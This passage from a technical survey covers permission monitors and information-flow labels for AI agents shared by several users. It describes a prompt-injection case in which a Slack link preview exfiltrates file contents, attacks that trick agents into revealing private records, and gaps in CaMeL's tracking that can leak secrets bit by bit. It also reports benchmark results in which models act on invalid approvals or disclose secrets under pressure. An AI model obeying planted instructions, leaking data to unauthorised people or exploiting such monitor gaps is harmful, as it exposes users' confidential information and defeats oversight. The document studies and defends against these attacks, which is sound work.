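V can include more than the members of the channel. In July 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger found a flaw in Anthropic's MCP server for Slack. As Kolhe describes it, a planted instruction makes the agent read sensitive files and post a link with their contents in the web address. Slack fetches the page to show a preview, which sends the data to the attacker's server. A monitor that took V from the membership list would have missed that recipient.

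A company may also treat reading and releasing figures as separate rights, so Alice may be allowed to read the figures but not release them to Bob. If she is allowed to release them, she should approve specific figures for specific people, using a control in the chat platform that the model can't operate.

### Rights that shrink with each contributor

The rule that counts everyone who influenced a call has a precedent in the security of ordinary programs. Before allowing a sensitive operation, Java and similar systems used to check the rights of every function still waiting for a result, but not of functions that had already finished. An untrusted plug-in could therefore return the name of an important file, and a trusted program might then delete that file with its own rights.

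In 2003 Martín Abadi and Cédric Fournet proposed history-based access control to close this gap. The program's current rights shrink to what each new piece of code may do, and they stay reduced after that code finishes. Applied to a channel, where R(p) is the set of things person p may do, the agent's rights after message t from person p would be

Cₜ = Cₜ₋₁ ∩ R(p).

Once Bob has written anything, even "good morning", the agent can no longer read the revenue figures for Alice. It regains that right only if the harness starts a new prompt without Bob's text or someone explicitly restores the right. Abadi and Fournet let trusted code restore rights when it takes responsibility for a result it has received. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is for Alice to inspect and approve the exact call.

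If Alice's figures were in the prompt before Bob's first message, they stay there when the rights shrink, so history-based control doesn't replace the disclosure rule.

Besanson also intersects rights, but only along the current chain of calls from one agent to the next. A sub-agent that has returned its answer is no longer in the chain, like the finished plug-in in Java, so its rights no longer count. Besanson therefore adds tags that record where imported text came from. A high-stakes action can then require that all the text that influenced it came from trusted sources.

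### Actions that need joint approval

Some actions should go ahead only if several people agree, and checking these actions against the rights those people have in common gives the wrong answer. Suppose a purchase needs a request from an employee, approval from a manager and a release of funds by the finance department. None of the three may make the purchase alone, so it isn't in the intersection of their rights, but they may make it together. Saltzer and Schroeder's committee is a better model. It has a principal of its own, so the three together get their own row in the access matrix.

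What Besanson calls all-of authority requires a current authorisation from everyone concerned. Under any-of authority, one qualified person is enough, as when any senior clinician may approve an emergency exception. All-of is the default, so a designer who wants any-of must declare it in advance and specify who qualifies. If a situation seems to need a rule that nobody declared, the system refers it to a person and does not let the agents negotiate an answer.

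*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents approval rules as lists of groups. The tool accepts an approval if every member of at least one group has signed. If three people must all approve a purchase, the list contains one group of three. If any of three clinicians can approve an exception, it contains three groups of one. If any two of three managers must agree, it contains three groups of two. Several signatures from one person count once, and each approval covers a specific action on a specific object for a limited time.

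The size of the smallest sufficient group is the authority cut:

κ(x) = min |Q|, over the groups Q that can authorise action x.

An attacker must compromise three people to get a false claim approved in the purchase case, one in the clinicians' case and two in the managers' case. These numbers assume that each person controls their own credential and that honest people don't sign claims they can't support. If two managers share a login, an attacker needs only one credential to sign as both.

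Zhu and colleagues gave agents invalid approvals in 48 simulated tasks. Llama 4 Maverick requested the protected action anyway in 54.2% of trials and Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 5. The tool carried out none of these requests because it is designed to check every approval and reject invalid ones. The differences between models show why this check should not depend on which model a company uses.

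In a separate test, an authenticated delegation made Claude and Nemotron choose the protected action 33 to 42 percentage points more often when the claim behind it was false, with similar increases when the claim was true. The models had no way to verify the claim, so the signature made them more likely to act without making them more accurate. The tool also verifies only who approved an action, so someone still has to check the claim itself, such as whether an invoice is real. When the researchers simulated enough compromised signers to satisfy the policy, Llama, the only model in that experiment, requested the action on a false claim every time, and the tool accepted it.

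### When the model decides

Three studies from 2026 bear on whether a model could make these decisions without an outside monitor. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on a benchmark called Muses-Bench. In one scenario, the model guards a resource such as a salary database, and its instructions specify who may see it. Authorised and unauthorised users talk to it for up to ten rounds. Some of the unauthorised ones claim false authority, apply pressure or play a role. The privacy score measures how well the model avoids disclosing secrets to them, and the utility score measures how well it serves authorised users. Results for five of the models show the range:

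| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

Only GPT-5.2 had a perfect privacy score, and it often failed to help people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most helpful of the 26 models but disclosed something to an unauthorised user in 36.3% of conversations. Many models also became worse at protecting privacy as the conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, so a model that refuses Bob once may not refuse him later in the same conversation.

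Giving models clearer instructions did not reliably help. In another scenario, users with different levels of authority gave conflicting instructions. Yang and colleagues added an authenticated list of users and their authority, and a procedure for resolving conflicts. These additions raised accuracy by 7.3 points for Qwen3-30B but lowered it by 5.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When job titles contradicted the stated levels of authority, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, which suggests that it relied partly on the titles.

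The number of speakers affects an agent's success even when the constraints stay the same. In a third scenario, where the agent schedules a meeting, the best model succeeded 80.1% of the time. When four of the models worked under the same constraints with a single organiser who answered for everyone, their success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) covers disclosure to someone outside the conversation. In its 125 workplace cases, an agent gathers material for one user and sends a message to a colleague, a superior or an outside party. Each case normally contains four items the recipient needs and four the recipient should not receive. Across nine models, the share of cases in which the agent disclosed at least one sensitive item ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. DeepSeek-R1's caution also led it to omit necessary items,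 of which it conveyed only 53.1%.

Instructing GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information reduced the disclosure rate from 27.8% to 21.3%, but it also reduced the share of necessary items conveyed from 93.0% to 81.0%. The disclosure rate nearly doubled when the user listed relevant sources for the agent without filtering them first. The user in these cases is entitled to everything the agent reads, so checking the user's rights would stop none of the disclosures. Checking the recipient's rights would stop only some, because Fu and colleagues also count disclosures that break a workplace norm without breaking an access rule.

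*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) takes access decisions away from the model. Ordinary code first looks up each user's permissions. A separate copy of the model then writes the reply for each user. Finally, a checker outside the model replaces any reply that contains a secret its recipient may not see. On the access-control part of Muses-Bench, the system scored a perfect 1.000 for privacy with all four models tested. With DeepSeek, utility rose from 0.597 to 0.989.

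The perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears, because the checker and the benchmark both search replies for exact strings from the same list of secrets. A reply that gives a salary as "a little under two hundred thousand" would pass both. The scores before the final check are more informative. DeepSeek's workers scored 0.932, close to the 0.926 of a single shared model. A model is unlikely to reproduce an exact secret unless the secret is in its prompt or the user typed it, so separating the workers probably did not keep every secret from the wrong one.

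A control experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests why that matters. They reran the salary-database conversations with the attacker as the only user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 protected secrets better than it had in the group, but GPT-5.2, which had leaked nothing in the group, leaked in 32% of conversations. The secret was in the model's prompt in both versions. Separating the users protects a secret reliably only if the harness also keeps it out of the model's prompt when the model serves someone who may not see it.

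### Separate contexts or common rights

Suppose Alice and Bob each have their own copy of the agent, and Bob's copy never receives the revenue figures. Each copy then has a single originating principal, as with the help-desk assistant. Bob can't extract the figures from his copy with clever questions, but he can still try to hijack Alice's copy, because it reads his messages in the thread. If her copy can post in the channel, the monitor must also check those posts against the disclosure rule.

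This protection costs money and removes some of the benefit of sharing an agent. Ten active people need up to ten prompts, and each copy has to process the same thread. Alice and Bob may get different answers to the same question without realising why. Bob can't ask the agent to continue something it started with Alice. The team may have wanted a shared agent because each member knew part of the answer.

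A single prompt limited to the rights all members share lets everyone take part in one conversation and get the same answers. The prompt contains nothing that the model would have to keep from anyone in the channel. However, Alice can't use the figures or have the agent change the forecast while Bob is a member. The harness also has to handle changes in membership. If a contractor joins, it must remove everything the contractor may not read, including summaries based on that material, or start a new prompt.

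A team could combine the two. The agent in the channel would work with the rights that all its members share, and when Alice needs the figures, the harness would start a private copy for her. That copy could read the channel, but it could send information back only if someone with the right to release it approved a specific answer. The channel agent would answer Bob's question about the designer from what everyone may know, or suggest that he ask someone in finance.

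### Shared memory and cached answers

Long-term memory can undo this separation. After a private conversation with Alice, the agent might save a note that revenue is too low to hire new staff, then retrieve it a week later to answer Bob.

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes attaching an audience to each item in memory, namely the people who were present when the agent recorded it. An item m may enter a prompt only if everyone who will see the current conversation belongs to that audience:

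V ⊆ Aud(m).

Something the agent learned in a group with Alice and Bob can therefore help it in a private conversation with Bob, but something Alice told it privately can't appear in the group. If the harness can't establish who is present, only public items may enter the model's context. The check runs before the model reads anything, because filtering the output can't undo a secret's effect on the rest of the answer. The rule also limits the harm from planted memories, since a false note can mislead only the people in its audience.

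Summaries need a further rule because they mix sources. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) restricts an indivisible summary to people who are in the audience of every source. If one source was for Alice and Bob and another for Alice and Carol, only Alice may see the summary. Someone can widen an item's audience with an explicit grant, but the grant doesn't extend to later summaries of that item.

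Liu tested the audience rule on 10,000 synthetic histories of conversations among several people. The rule kept every forbidden item out of the prompts, as it must if the recorded identities are correct, while retrieval by relevance alone put forbidden items into 82% of prompts. The effect on usefulness was less predictable. Liu measured how much of the permitted, relevant material appeared among the top five results, and the score was 0.972 with the audience rule, 0.740 with a separate memory for each session and 0.674 with retrieval by relevance alone. Separate memories left out facts the agent had learned in other conversations with the same people, and retrieval by relevance alone filled some of the five places with facts about other people.

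Both of Liu's designs are for a personal agent whose owner may see everything, but neither Alice nor Bob owns the agent in the channel, so a team would have to decide who may widen an audience. Presence is also an imperfect substitute for permission. When the agent reads the revenue figures from a database, the database's access rules should determine the audience, not who was in the conversation. If the agent once posted the figures in the channel by mistake and relied on a record of who was present, it would treat Bob as entitled to them from then on.

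Cached answers also need permission checks. To save time, a harness may store an answer and return it when someone repeats the question. If it looks up answers only by the wording, Bob can ask Alice's question and receive her answer with no tool call for a monitor to check. Adding the person's name to the lookup prevents this but saves much less time. The harness could instead treat each stored answer as a summary, readable only by people who may see all of its sources, and check the current viewers against current permissions every time it returns the answer. Stored refusals need the same check. Without it, if Bob asked first and was refused, Alice would receive the same refusal even though she is entitled to see the figures.

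## Tracking authority through the model's context

A shared agent's reply to Bob can depend on revenue figures that it read for Alice, even if the reply contains none of them. Information-flow control tracks such dependencies. The system attaches a label to every piece of data. Anything computed from several pieces gets a label at least as strict as each of their labels, and the monitor checks each tool call against the label of the data that influenced it.

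Ordinary access control can limit who reads a file, but not what the reader does with the contents afterwards. *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) made this point about downloaded programs that users did not trust. It applies equally to an agent that reads a file for one person and then answers another.

### Labels and how they combine

A label usually has two parts. The confidentiality part specifies who may read the data, and the integrity part specifies how far the system trusts its source. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) combines confidentiality labels by the same rule that Liu uses for summaries in memory, under which only people who may read every source of a text may read the text itself. For integrity, a text derived from a trusted and an untrusted source counts as untrusted.

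Labels that several principals own come from Myers and Liskov. In their model, each owner of the data has a separate list of permitted readers. Suppose the finance team allows only Alice to read the revenue figures, and Bob allows Alice and himself to read his planning notes. A summary of both has the label

{Finance: Alice; Bob: Alice, Bob}.

Only people on every owner's list may read the summary, and here that is just Alice. An owner can loosen its own part of the label but nobody else's. If the finance team adds Bob to its list, he may read the summary. Alice can't add him, because she can read the figures but doesn't own them. If the system merged the two lists into {Alice}, it would lose the record of whose consent Bob needs.

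Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, use a simpler label without owners. It is a pair (R, t), where R is the set of permitted readers and t is a trust level, such as "suspicious" or "trusted". Two labels combine as

(R₁, t₁) ∧ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂)).

The agent's prompt gets a label that combines the labels of everything in it, and the model's next output inherits that label. This is cautious, because the output may not depend on most of the prompt, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes more precise tracking through a language model as an open problem. Costa and colleagues mention a partial solution, in which a system estimates which messages influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those messages alone. The new answer needs only the labels of those messages, since the model received nothing else.

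### Alice, Bob and an outside email

Suppose Alice asks the agent in the team channel to check the revenue file and then an email from a supplier. She and Bob are both allowed to read the email, but its author is a stranger.

| What enters the prompt | Its label | Label of the prompt afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's request | ({Alice, Bob}, trusted) | ({Alice, Bob}, trusted) |
| The revenue file | ({Alice}, trusted) | ({Alice}, trusted) |
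| The supplier's email | ({Alice, Bob}, suspicious) | ({Alice}, suspicious) |

The model now proposes to post a message in the channel. Everyone who will see the post must be in R, but Bob will see it and R is {Alice}, so the monitor refuses. The monitor also refuses a proposed payment, because the payment tool requires the level "trusted" and the prompt is only "suspicious". It would still allow a private message to Alice, provided the messaging tool has no trust requirement.

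The reader set protects against disclosure, so reading the revenue file would have blocked the post but not the payment. Reading the email would have blocked only the payment, through the trust level, which protects against hijacking. The monitor blocks the payment because the email could have caused it, so it doesn't need to detect an attack in the email or establish that the email did cause the payment.

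Costa and colleagues put wrapper code around each tool to label its results, and they treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. A company that adopts labels gradually will have some tools whose results have no labels. APPA marks these results as "unknown" and lets the agent continue until a call depends on the missing part of the label. An operator-approved component must then supply a label within a fixed limit, or the call fails.

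### Tools that read and send in one call

Some tools fetch data and send it in the same call. Suppose a "share report" tool reads the revenue file and posts it in the channel. At the start of the conversation, the prompt has the label ({Alice, Bob}, trusted). A monitor that checks this label allows the call, and Bob receives the figures before the monitor can tighten the label.

The monitor must instead check the label that the call will produce. If the tool declares that its result has the label d, the monitor computes L ∧ d before the call. Here L ∧ d is ({Alice}, trusted), so the monitor refuses the post before the tool reads anything. The tests by Kravchenko and colleagues include a tool of this kind, which emails a confidential legal packet to outside counsel.

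This check depends on an accurate declaration. APPA checks the actual result again before it enters the prompt, but by then the tool may already have sent something. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that a tool may begin forwarding data to an outside service under the same name and arguments, so an operator must update the declaration when the tool's behaviour changes. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime system for agents, adds that a tool with several recipients must declare all of them. Otherwise, the monitor might approve a message to Alice that also goes to Bob.

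### Labels only tighten

Intersecting sets of readers can only remove readers, and taking the minimum trust level can only lower trust. Once the prompt's label excludes Bob, reading a public handbook doesn't add him back. In a channel with 20 members and two trust levels, the label can tighten at most 21 times, once for each member and once for trust. After all 21, the agent isn't allowed to send anything to anyone.

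A real session may become nearly useless much sooner. Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in addition to its planted attacks. The table gives the percentage of tasks that an agent based on GPT-4o completed when nobody attacked it. FIDES is their own design, which tries to keep the label from tightening:

| Group of tasks | Ordinary agent, no label checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
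|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Label checks cut the number of tasks the ordinary agent completed by more than half in every group except travel. The checks allow the agent to use many travel tools after it has read untrusted text, as long as no confidential data leaves. In banking, many tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity rule prohibits.

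### Keeping fetched text away from the planner

If the model that chooses the tool calls never reads the fetched text, that text can't tighten the label of the model's prompt. Simon Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 under the name "dual LLM". A planning model can call tools but never reads untrusted data, which is read instead by a quarantined model that has no tools.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, applies this idea by having the planning model translate the user's request into code before it sees any tool results. An interpreter runs the code, records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks each tool call against a policy. An instruction planted in an email therefore can't add a step to the program, though it may still affect a value that the program uses.

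FIDES, the design by Costa and colleagues, keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses one call at a time. When a tool returns data that would tighten the prompt's label, the harness stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. For example, to send a colleague a summary of three emails, the planner first calls the email tool, and the harness stores the result in a variable. The planner then uses the quarantined model to summarise that variable into a second one, which it sends to the colleague. The monitor can allow the message because the planner chose the tool and the recipient without reading the emails. Malicious text in an email might still cause the quarantined model to write an empty or misleading summary.

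Some tasks require the planner to know something about the data. When a user wants a calendar entry only if one of the emails requests a meeting, the planner can ask the quarantined model for a yes or no and read only that answer. Costa and colleagues include a value's type in its label, so a policy can treat a yes or no from an untrusted email more leniently than free text, which can contain an instruction. When a short answer isn't enough, the planner can inspect the whole variable and accept the more restrictive label.

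But a single yes or no can matter a great deal. Zhou and Zhang give the example of asking a source "is this draft approved for external release?" The format leaves no room for an injected instruction, but the answer determines whether confidential data leaves the company, so the answer should count only if the source has the authority to approve the release. Short answers are also no safer for confidentiality. The yes-or-no answer to Bob's question about the designer is itself the information about revenue that he wants.

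On AgentDojo, attackers succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent without label checks, 21 times against FIDES with its checks off, and never against FIDES with its checks on. (The benchmark's own scoring recorded three successes with the checks on, but Costa and colleagues inspected these and found no real injection.) Costa and colleagues made the defence's task easier by labelling a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every place an attack could come from. A company would have to identify those places itself.

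CaMeL stops attacks too, but it completes fewer tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran it on AgentDojo through an adapter. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own design. In the *Kairos* comparison, CaMeL also completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. All three papers present competing designs, but their results agree. Extending CaMeL to several agents that pass work to one another seems to reduce task completion only slightly further. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), most of the loss came from applying CaMeL to each agent individually.

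Neither system tracks every dependency. FIDES restricts the data in a call but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of calls. If the agent books an interview room only when revenue is high, Bob can infer from the booking that revenue is high. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because a rule that prevented it would forbid almost every visible action after the agent had read a secret.

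CaMeL tracks conditions, but Garby and colleagues describe a gap. In their example, a program sets two public variables, "rich" and "check", to true. If the account balance is above a threshold, the program sets "check" to false. If "check" is still true, it sets "rich" to false. When the balance is high, the second assignment does not run, so CaMeL never adds a secret label to "rich" and lets the program email its value to anyone, even though "rich" is still true only because the balance is high. They also found that CaMeL's retry loop runs outside the part that tracks labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can reveal one bit, so an attacker who can trigger repeated attempts could extract a whole secret.

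### Confined side branches

APPA lets an agent open a temporary branch to read something that would tighten its label. The branch starts with a copy of the conversation and the agent's current label. Otherwise, an agent that had read the revenue figures could send them from a branch with a clean label. Whatever the branch reads tightens only its own label, and the harness discards its transcript when it finishes. The branch can keep its tools because the monitor checks its calls against the branch's label. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) makes the same argument about sub-agents that read untrusted text.

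The branch can return a value to the main conversation in a form that the agent fixed beforehand. In one example, a support agent's branch reads a public web page and returns a ticket number, a severity from a fixed list and a component name, with no free text. The page's author can't send an instruction through these values but can still cause the branch to report a false severity. The operator must therefore decide whether the main conversation may treat the values as trusted, and whether people barred from the original data may see them. Discarding a branch doesn't undo anything it did outside the conversation, such as sending an email.

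After a refusal, an authority (a person, a fixed rule or another model) can also approve the exact call once without changing the label. Or an approved program can remove the sensitive parts of a document and give the result a looser label. APPA lists the available options in each refusal, so the agent doesn't have to guess what to try next.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested this on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 corporate tasks, with three models. With the guard, the agents completed 87–91% of the tasks, and no attack succeeded in 600 runs. Without it, they completed 87–94%, but an attack succeeded in 26–45% of runs. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88.0% of the tasks with the full system, 56.5% without branches and 35.0% without the options for continuing after a refusal. Security was the same in all three cases, so the branches and options mainly helped the agent finish its work.

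These are the best figures for any of the label systems, but Kravchenko and colleagues designed Bench-Corp to exercise APPA's mechanisms. Their FIDES configurations completed 36–46% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded in 26–35% of runs. This was partly because the policies they wrote for FIDES did not express some of the rules the tasks tested. On AgentThreatBench, which other people wrote, APPA again stopped every attack, across 720 runs, but completed only 64.2–76.7% of the tasks. With one of the three models, a FIDES configuration completed more tasks than APPA under ordinary prompting (72.5% against 64.2%), though 0.8% of the attacks on it succeeded.

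The evaluation excludes AgentDojo for two reasons that also affect how to read other results. GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of the planted instructions in 160 unprotected runs, so a defence tested with that model would score perfectly even if it did nothing. AgentDojo tasks also tend to end after one main action, so they can't show whether an agent is still useful later in a session.

### Checking the whole plan first

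*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) checks labels before any tool runs. For each request, the planning model writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step, including conditions and loops. A verifier computes the label of every value in the plan and rejects the whole plan if any call would break a rule. Ordinary code then runs an accepted plan exactly as written. The planning model never sees the results or the reason for a rejection, so an attacker can't use either to influence a revised plan.

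The verifier examines both branches of every condition, including the one that won't run, and gives each step inside them the condition's label. Variables set inside a branch can't be used outside it. These rules prevent the trick with "rich", but they also make the verifier refuse some harmless plans.

SPA also keeps labels from one request to the next. Suppose a user asks on Monday for an invoice that contains an attacker's account number, and on Tuesday says "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". The planning model then receives a description of the stored invoice but not its contents. The account number is still labeled low-trust, so the verifier rejects the payment. It would reject a payment to an honest supplier for the same reason, unless someone had first confirmed that the account number was genuine.

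With GPT-5.4 nano on AgentDojo, SPA completed 53.0% of ordinary tasks without label checks and 29.0% with them. The checks reduced successful attacks from four out of 949 (0.4%) to zero. Most of the protection in this test therefore came from fixing the plan in advance, or from the model's own resistance. In a version of the benchmark that spreads each task over several requests, the checks reduced task completion from 62.5% to 35.3% and successful attacks from 0.3% to 0.2%. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that these attacks rarely exploit stored data, the threat SPA's persistent labels are meant to address.

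### Planning with the labels in view

In CaMeL and FIDES, the planning model isn't shown the rules that the monitor will apply, so it may tighten its label unnecessarily. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces Prudentia, a system built on FIDES that shows the model the current label and each tool's policy. Before the model opens a variable, it has to state why it needs the contents and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. The monitor still enforces the same rules, so a bad plan may waste time but can't get around a check.

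Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a text instead of approving each call. Endorsement raises the text's label to "trusted". If an email contains ten things to do, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. But the user may overlook a planted instruction in the email, and endorsing the email would make that instruction trusted too. Kolluri and colleagues did not add a similar way to let more people read private data, because whether that is appropriate depends on the message.

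They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to label systems because the unprotected agents in benchmarks act without asking, whereas real products often ask a person before every important action. They counted how many AgentDojo tasks each agent finished with no human approval. With the o3-mini model, an agent that must ask before every important action finished 24.3%. Adding label checks, so that it asked only when a call broke a rule, raised this to 35.5%. FIDES finished 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed about half as many approvals.

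On WASP, a benchmark for browser agents, planted instructions diverted an unprotected agent in 14.6–61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the website. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals in these tests. The user's tasks, posting a comment or upvoting a post, suit this method unusually well because neither requires the planner to read what strangers have written.

### From one trusted user to several

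FIDES, CaMeL, Prudentia and SPA all assume that the user is trustworthy and that attacks come from outside data. In a team channel, this assumption would give Bob's messages the same standing as Alice's. APPA's labels list individual readers, and one Bench-Corp task allows a merger brief to go to the chief financial officer but not to a controller. But every task in that benchmark starts with a single request, so the tests don't cover people who give the agent conflicting instructions.

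To support several users, the first change would be to label their messages as well. FIDES treats a user's message as trusted and public by default but permits other labels. The harness already has information on who wrote each message and who could read it, so it can include both in the label.

A single scale of trust is also too simple. Alice may change the revenue forecast and Bob may not, but Bob may be the one who approves travel. No ranking of the two is right for both jobs. Costa and colleagues describe an alternative in which the integrity part of a label is the set W of people who may have contributed to the data. Labels then combine as

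(R₁, W₁) and (R₂, W₂) give (R₁ ∩ R₂, W₁ ∪ W₂).

A shared agent has separate rules for acting and disclosing. The rules for acting use W, the people whose text may have influenced a call, and the rules for disclosing use R, the people who may read the data behind it.

These labels, combined with a separate planner and reader, would also let Alice receive the private summary that a cautious monitor would otherwise refuse because Bob wrote part of the thread. The planner reads only Alice's request, so W is {Alice} for its choice of tool and recipient. The thread and the revenue figures stay in variables. The quarantined model writes a summary that only Alice may read, and the planner sends it to her. Bob's text may distort the summary but can't change where it goes. When Bob asks his own question, the harness must start another planner that reads only his request, which brings back some of the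 drawbacks of separate contexts.

Only someone with the relevant authority should be able to grant an exception. An endorsement, for example, should count only for actions that the endorser is allowed to take. Otherwise, Bob could endorse his own instruction as trusted for everyone and have the agent carry it out with Alice's rights. For releasing data, Myers and Liskov's lists of owners would let the monitor ask the finance team about the revenue figures, but APPA's merged set can't show whom to ask.

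Some recent systems do parts of this. *Agent libOS* combines the identities of the people and customers behind the data as well as its sensitivity. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) treats the person talking to the agent as a possible adversary who wants someone else's private data. In one attack, the adversary shares a half-finished document and asks the agent to fill in its part. In another, the adversary asks the agent to delete the false entries from a list of true and false private facts, which reveals the true ones. With an elaborate prompt telling it to check identity and consent, the model still leaked 43.8–75.6% of the private items under attacks like these, because it didn't recognise them as requests for information.

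Their defence, FlowSeal, labels each private record with its owner and checks every call that writes or shares something, whether or not the model has detected a privacy problem. It reduced leakage to between 0 and 3.3% across eight attacks and completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. FlowSeal still uses a language model to judge whether a proposed output reveals a protected record, but that model isn't given the conversation. FlowSeal also doesn't defend against planted instructions, which the systems that treat their user as trusted are mainly designed to stop.

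The multi-user tests by Yang and colleagues would suit a system that combined the two. In these tests, each user has a private context, everyone has access to a shared one, and the agent decides after each turn what to copy from the private contexts into the shared one. With labels, the model could only propose a copy, and the monitor would check whether everyone who can read the shared context is allowed to see the copied information.

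## What can be verified about such a monitor

Anderson wanted a monitor small enough for people to analyse completely. Some recent monitors for agents come with proofs that a computer has checked. But a claim that a monitor is "verified" can mean any of four things, and each can be false while the others are true:

| Claim | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The monitor's code follows its specification | The specification limits payments, but the code lets an invalid amount through |
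| The policy has the properties its author intended | A rule meant for the intern's own record also covers the director's |
| Every call reaches the monitor | A script opens the personnel database directly |
| The agent as a whole is secure | The monitor checks every call correctly, but the agent repeats the director's salary from its prompt |

Proofs usually concern the code, the policy or a simplified model of the agent. They assume that every call reaches the monitor, so evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, such as a sandbox with a single exit or a gateway that holds all the credentials.

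### What a run-time monitor can enforce

Even a perfect monitor can't enforce every policy. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* describes exactly which policies a mechanism can enforce by watching a program run. As Basin (2012) summarises the result, such a policy must be a safety property. This means that the sequence of actions in a run is enough to decide whether the run complies, and that a compliant run has not broken the policy at any earlier point. The slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* connect the result with Anderson's reference monitor, which must use what has happened so far to decide whether to block an action.

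A check of the requester's rights fits this description. If the agent tries to read the director's record for the intern, the violation is already present in the proposed call, so the monitor can stop it. Limits on the number of payments and rules about history, such as "no email after reading the payroll", also fit.

The monitor cannot enforce a rule that the agent must eventually pay every approved invoice, because at any moment the agent might still pay. It also cannot enforce a rule that Bob must learn nothing about revenue from the agent's replies. Checking whether a reply depends on the revenue figures requires knowing what the agent would have written if the figures had been different, and the monitor has access only to the current run. It can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as no posts in the channel once the agent has read the figures. Labels work this way, which is why they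 also block harmless messages.

### Permissions that run out

*Agenra* goes further than most systems in proving properties of both the monitor and its policy. Its core is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, and the proofs cover the same functions that check live calls.

Every effect of a call needs a permission from each of two lists, one for the user's permissions and one for the application's own limits. The lists resemble the user's and the operator's parts of effective authority, except that each permission also has a quota, which is one use by default. If the user's list allows two emails and the application's allows one, the monitor blocks the second. The monitor deducts one use from each list before the tool runs and does not restore it if the tool fails.

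Quotas have a surprising consequence. Suppose a task requires the agent to delete files A and B once each. Permission 1 allows one deletion of B, and permission 2 allows one deletion of A. For each call, the monitor uses the first permission in the list that fits and still has uses left. A developer then widens permission 1 so that it covers either file:

| Calls | Original permissions | After the change |
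|---|---|---|
| Delete A, then B | Both allowed | B refused, because A has used up permission 1 |
| Delete A twice | Second deletion refused | Both allowed, using permissions 1 and 2 |

The wider permission breaks the legitimate task and allows something the original policy prevented. A developer who checked each deletion separately would not notice, because the new policy allows each one.

A cleverer monitor might have saved permission 1 for B, but no monitor can always make the right choice without knowing the agent's later calls. Suppose one permission allows deleting A or B and another allows deleting A or C, each for a single use. When the agent deletes A, the monitor has to use up one of them. If it uses the first, the agent can't delete B later, and if it uses the second, the agent can't delete C.

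A developer who changes a policy therefore has two separate questions to answer: whether the new policy still excludes everything it should, and whether it still allows every legitimate sequence of calls. If Adm(U, L) is the set of sequences that the monitor allows under the user's list U and the application's list L, a change to U′ and L′ preserves existing work when

Adm(U, L) ⊆ Adm(U′, L′).

A change can still allow every sequence the original list allowed and yet be unsafe. For example, adding another permission for A at the end of the list lets the agent delete A twice.

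To prove that a policy change preserves existing work, the system matches the usage counters under the old policy with those under the new one. It must show that whenever the old permissions can cover a call, the new ones can too, and that the counters still match afterwards. Then the new policy allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed, of any length. A Python program generates the matching and Lean checks it, so an incorrect matching can't produce a false certificate.

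The developers tested the method on 51 policy revisions, including all 24 orderings of a policy with four permissions. A separately written program explored the possible sequences and found that 21 revisions preserved existing work and 30 did not. The checks certified all 21 and none of the 30, and replays confirmed every lost workflow. Because the developers wrote the revisions themselves, the result does not show how often the checks would succeed on changes to real software. (A failure to certify a change also doesn't prove that the change is harmful.)

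The one real change they tried came from Dyad, an open-source app builder whose developers raised its agent's free quota from five messages to ten in April 2026. Lean certified the increase. But Dyad refunds failed messages and renews the quota after a time, and the formal model does neither, so the certificate covers only successful messages within one quota period.

When no certificate is available, the system can search through every sequence of calls up to a chosen length. In an example where the agent looks up Alice's address and sends her a report, a search of up to six events took 0.8 seconds and a search of up to eight took 154 seconds, so this approach is practical only for short tasks.
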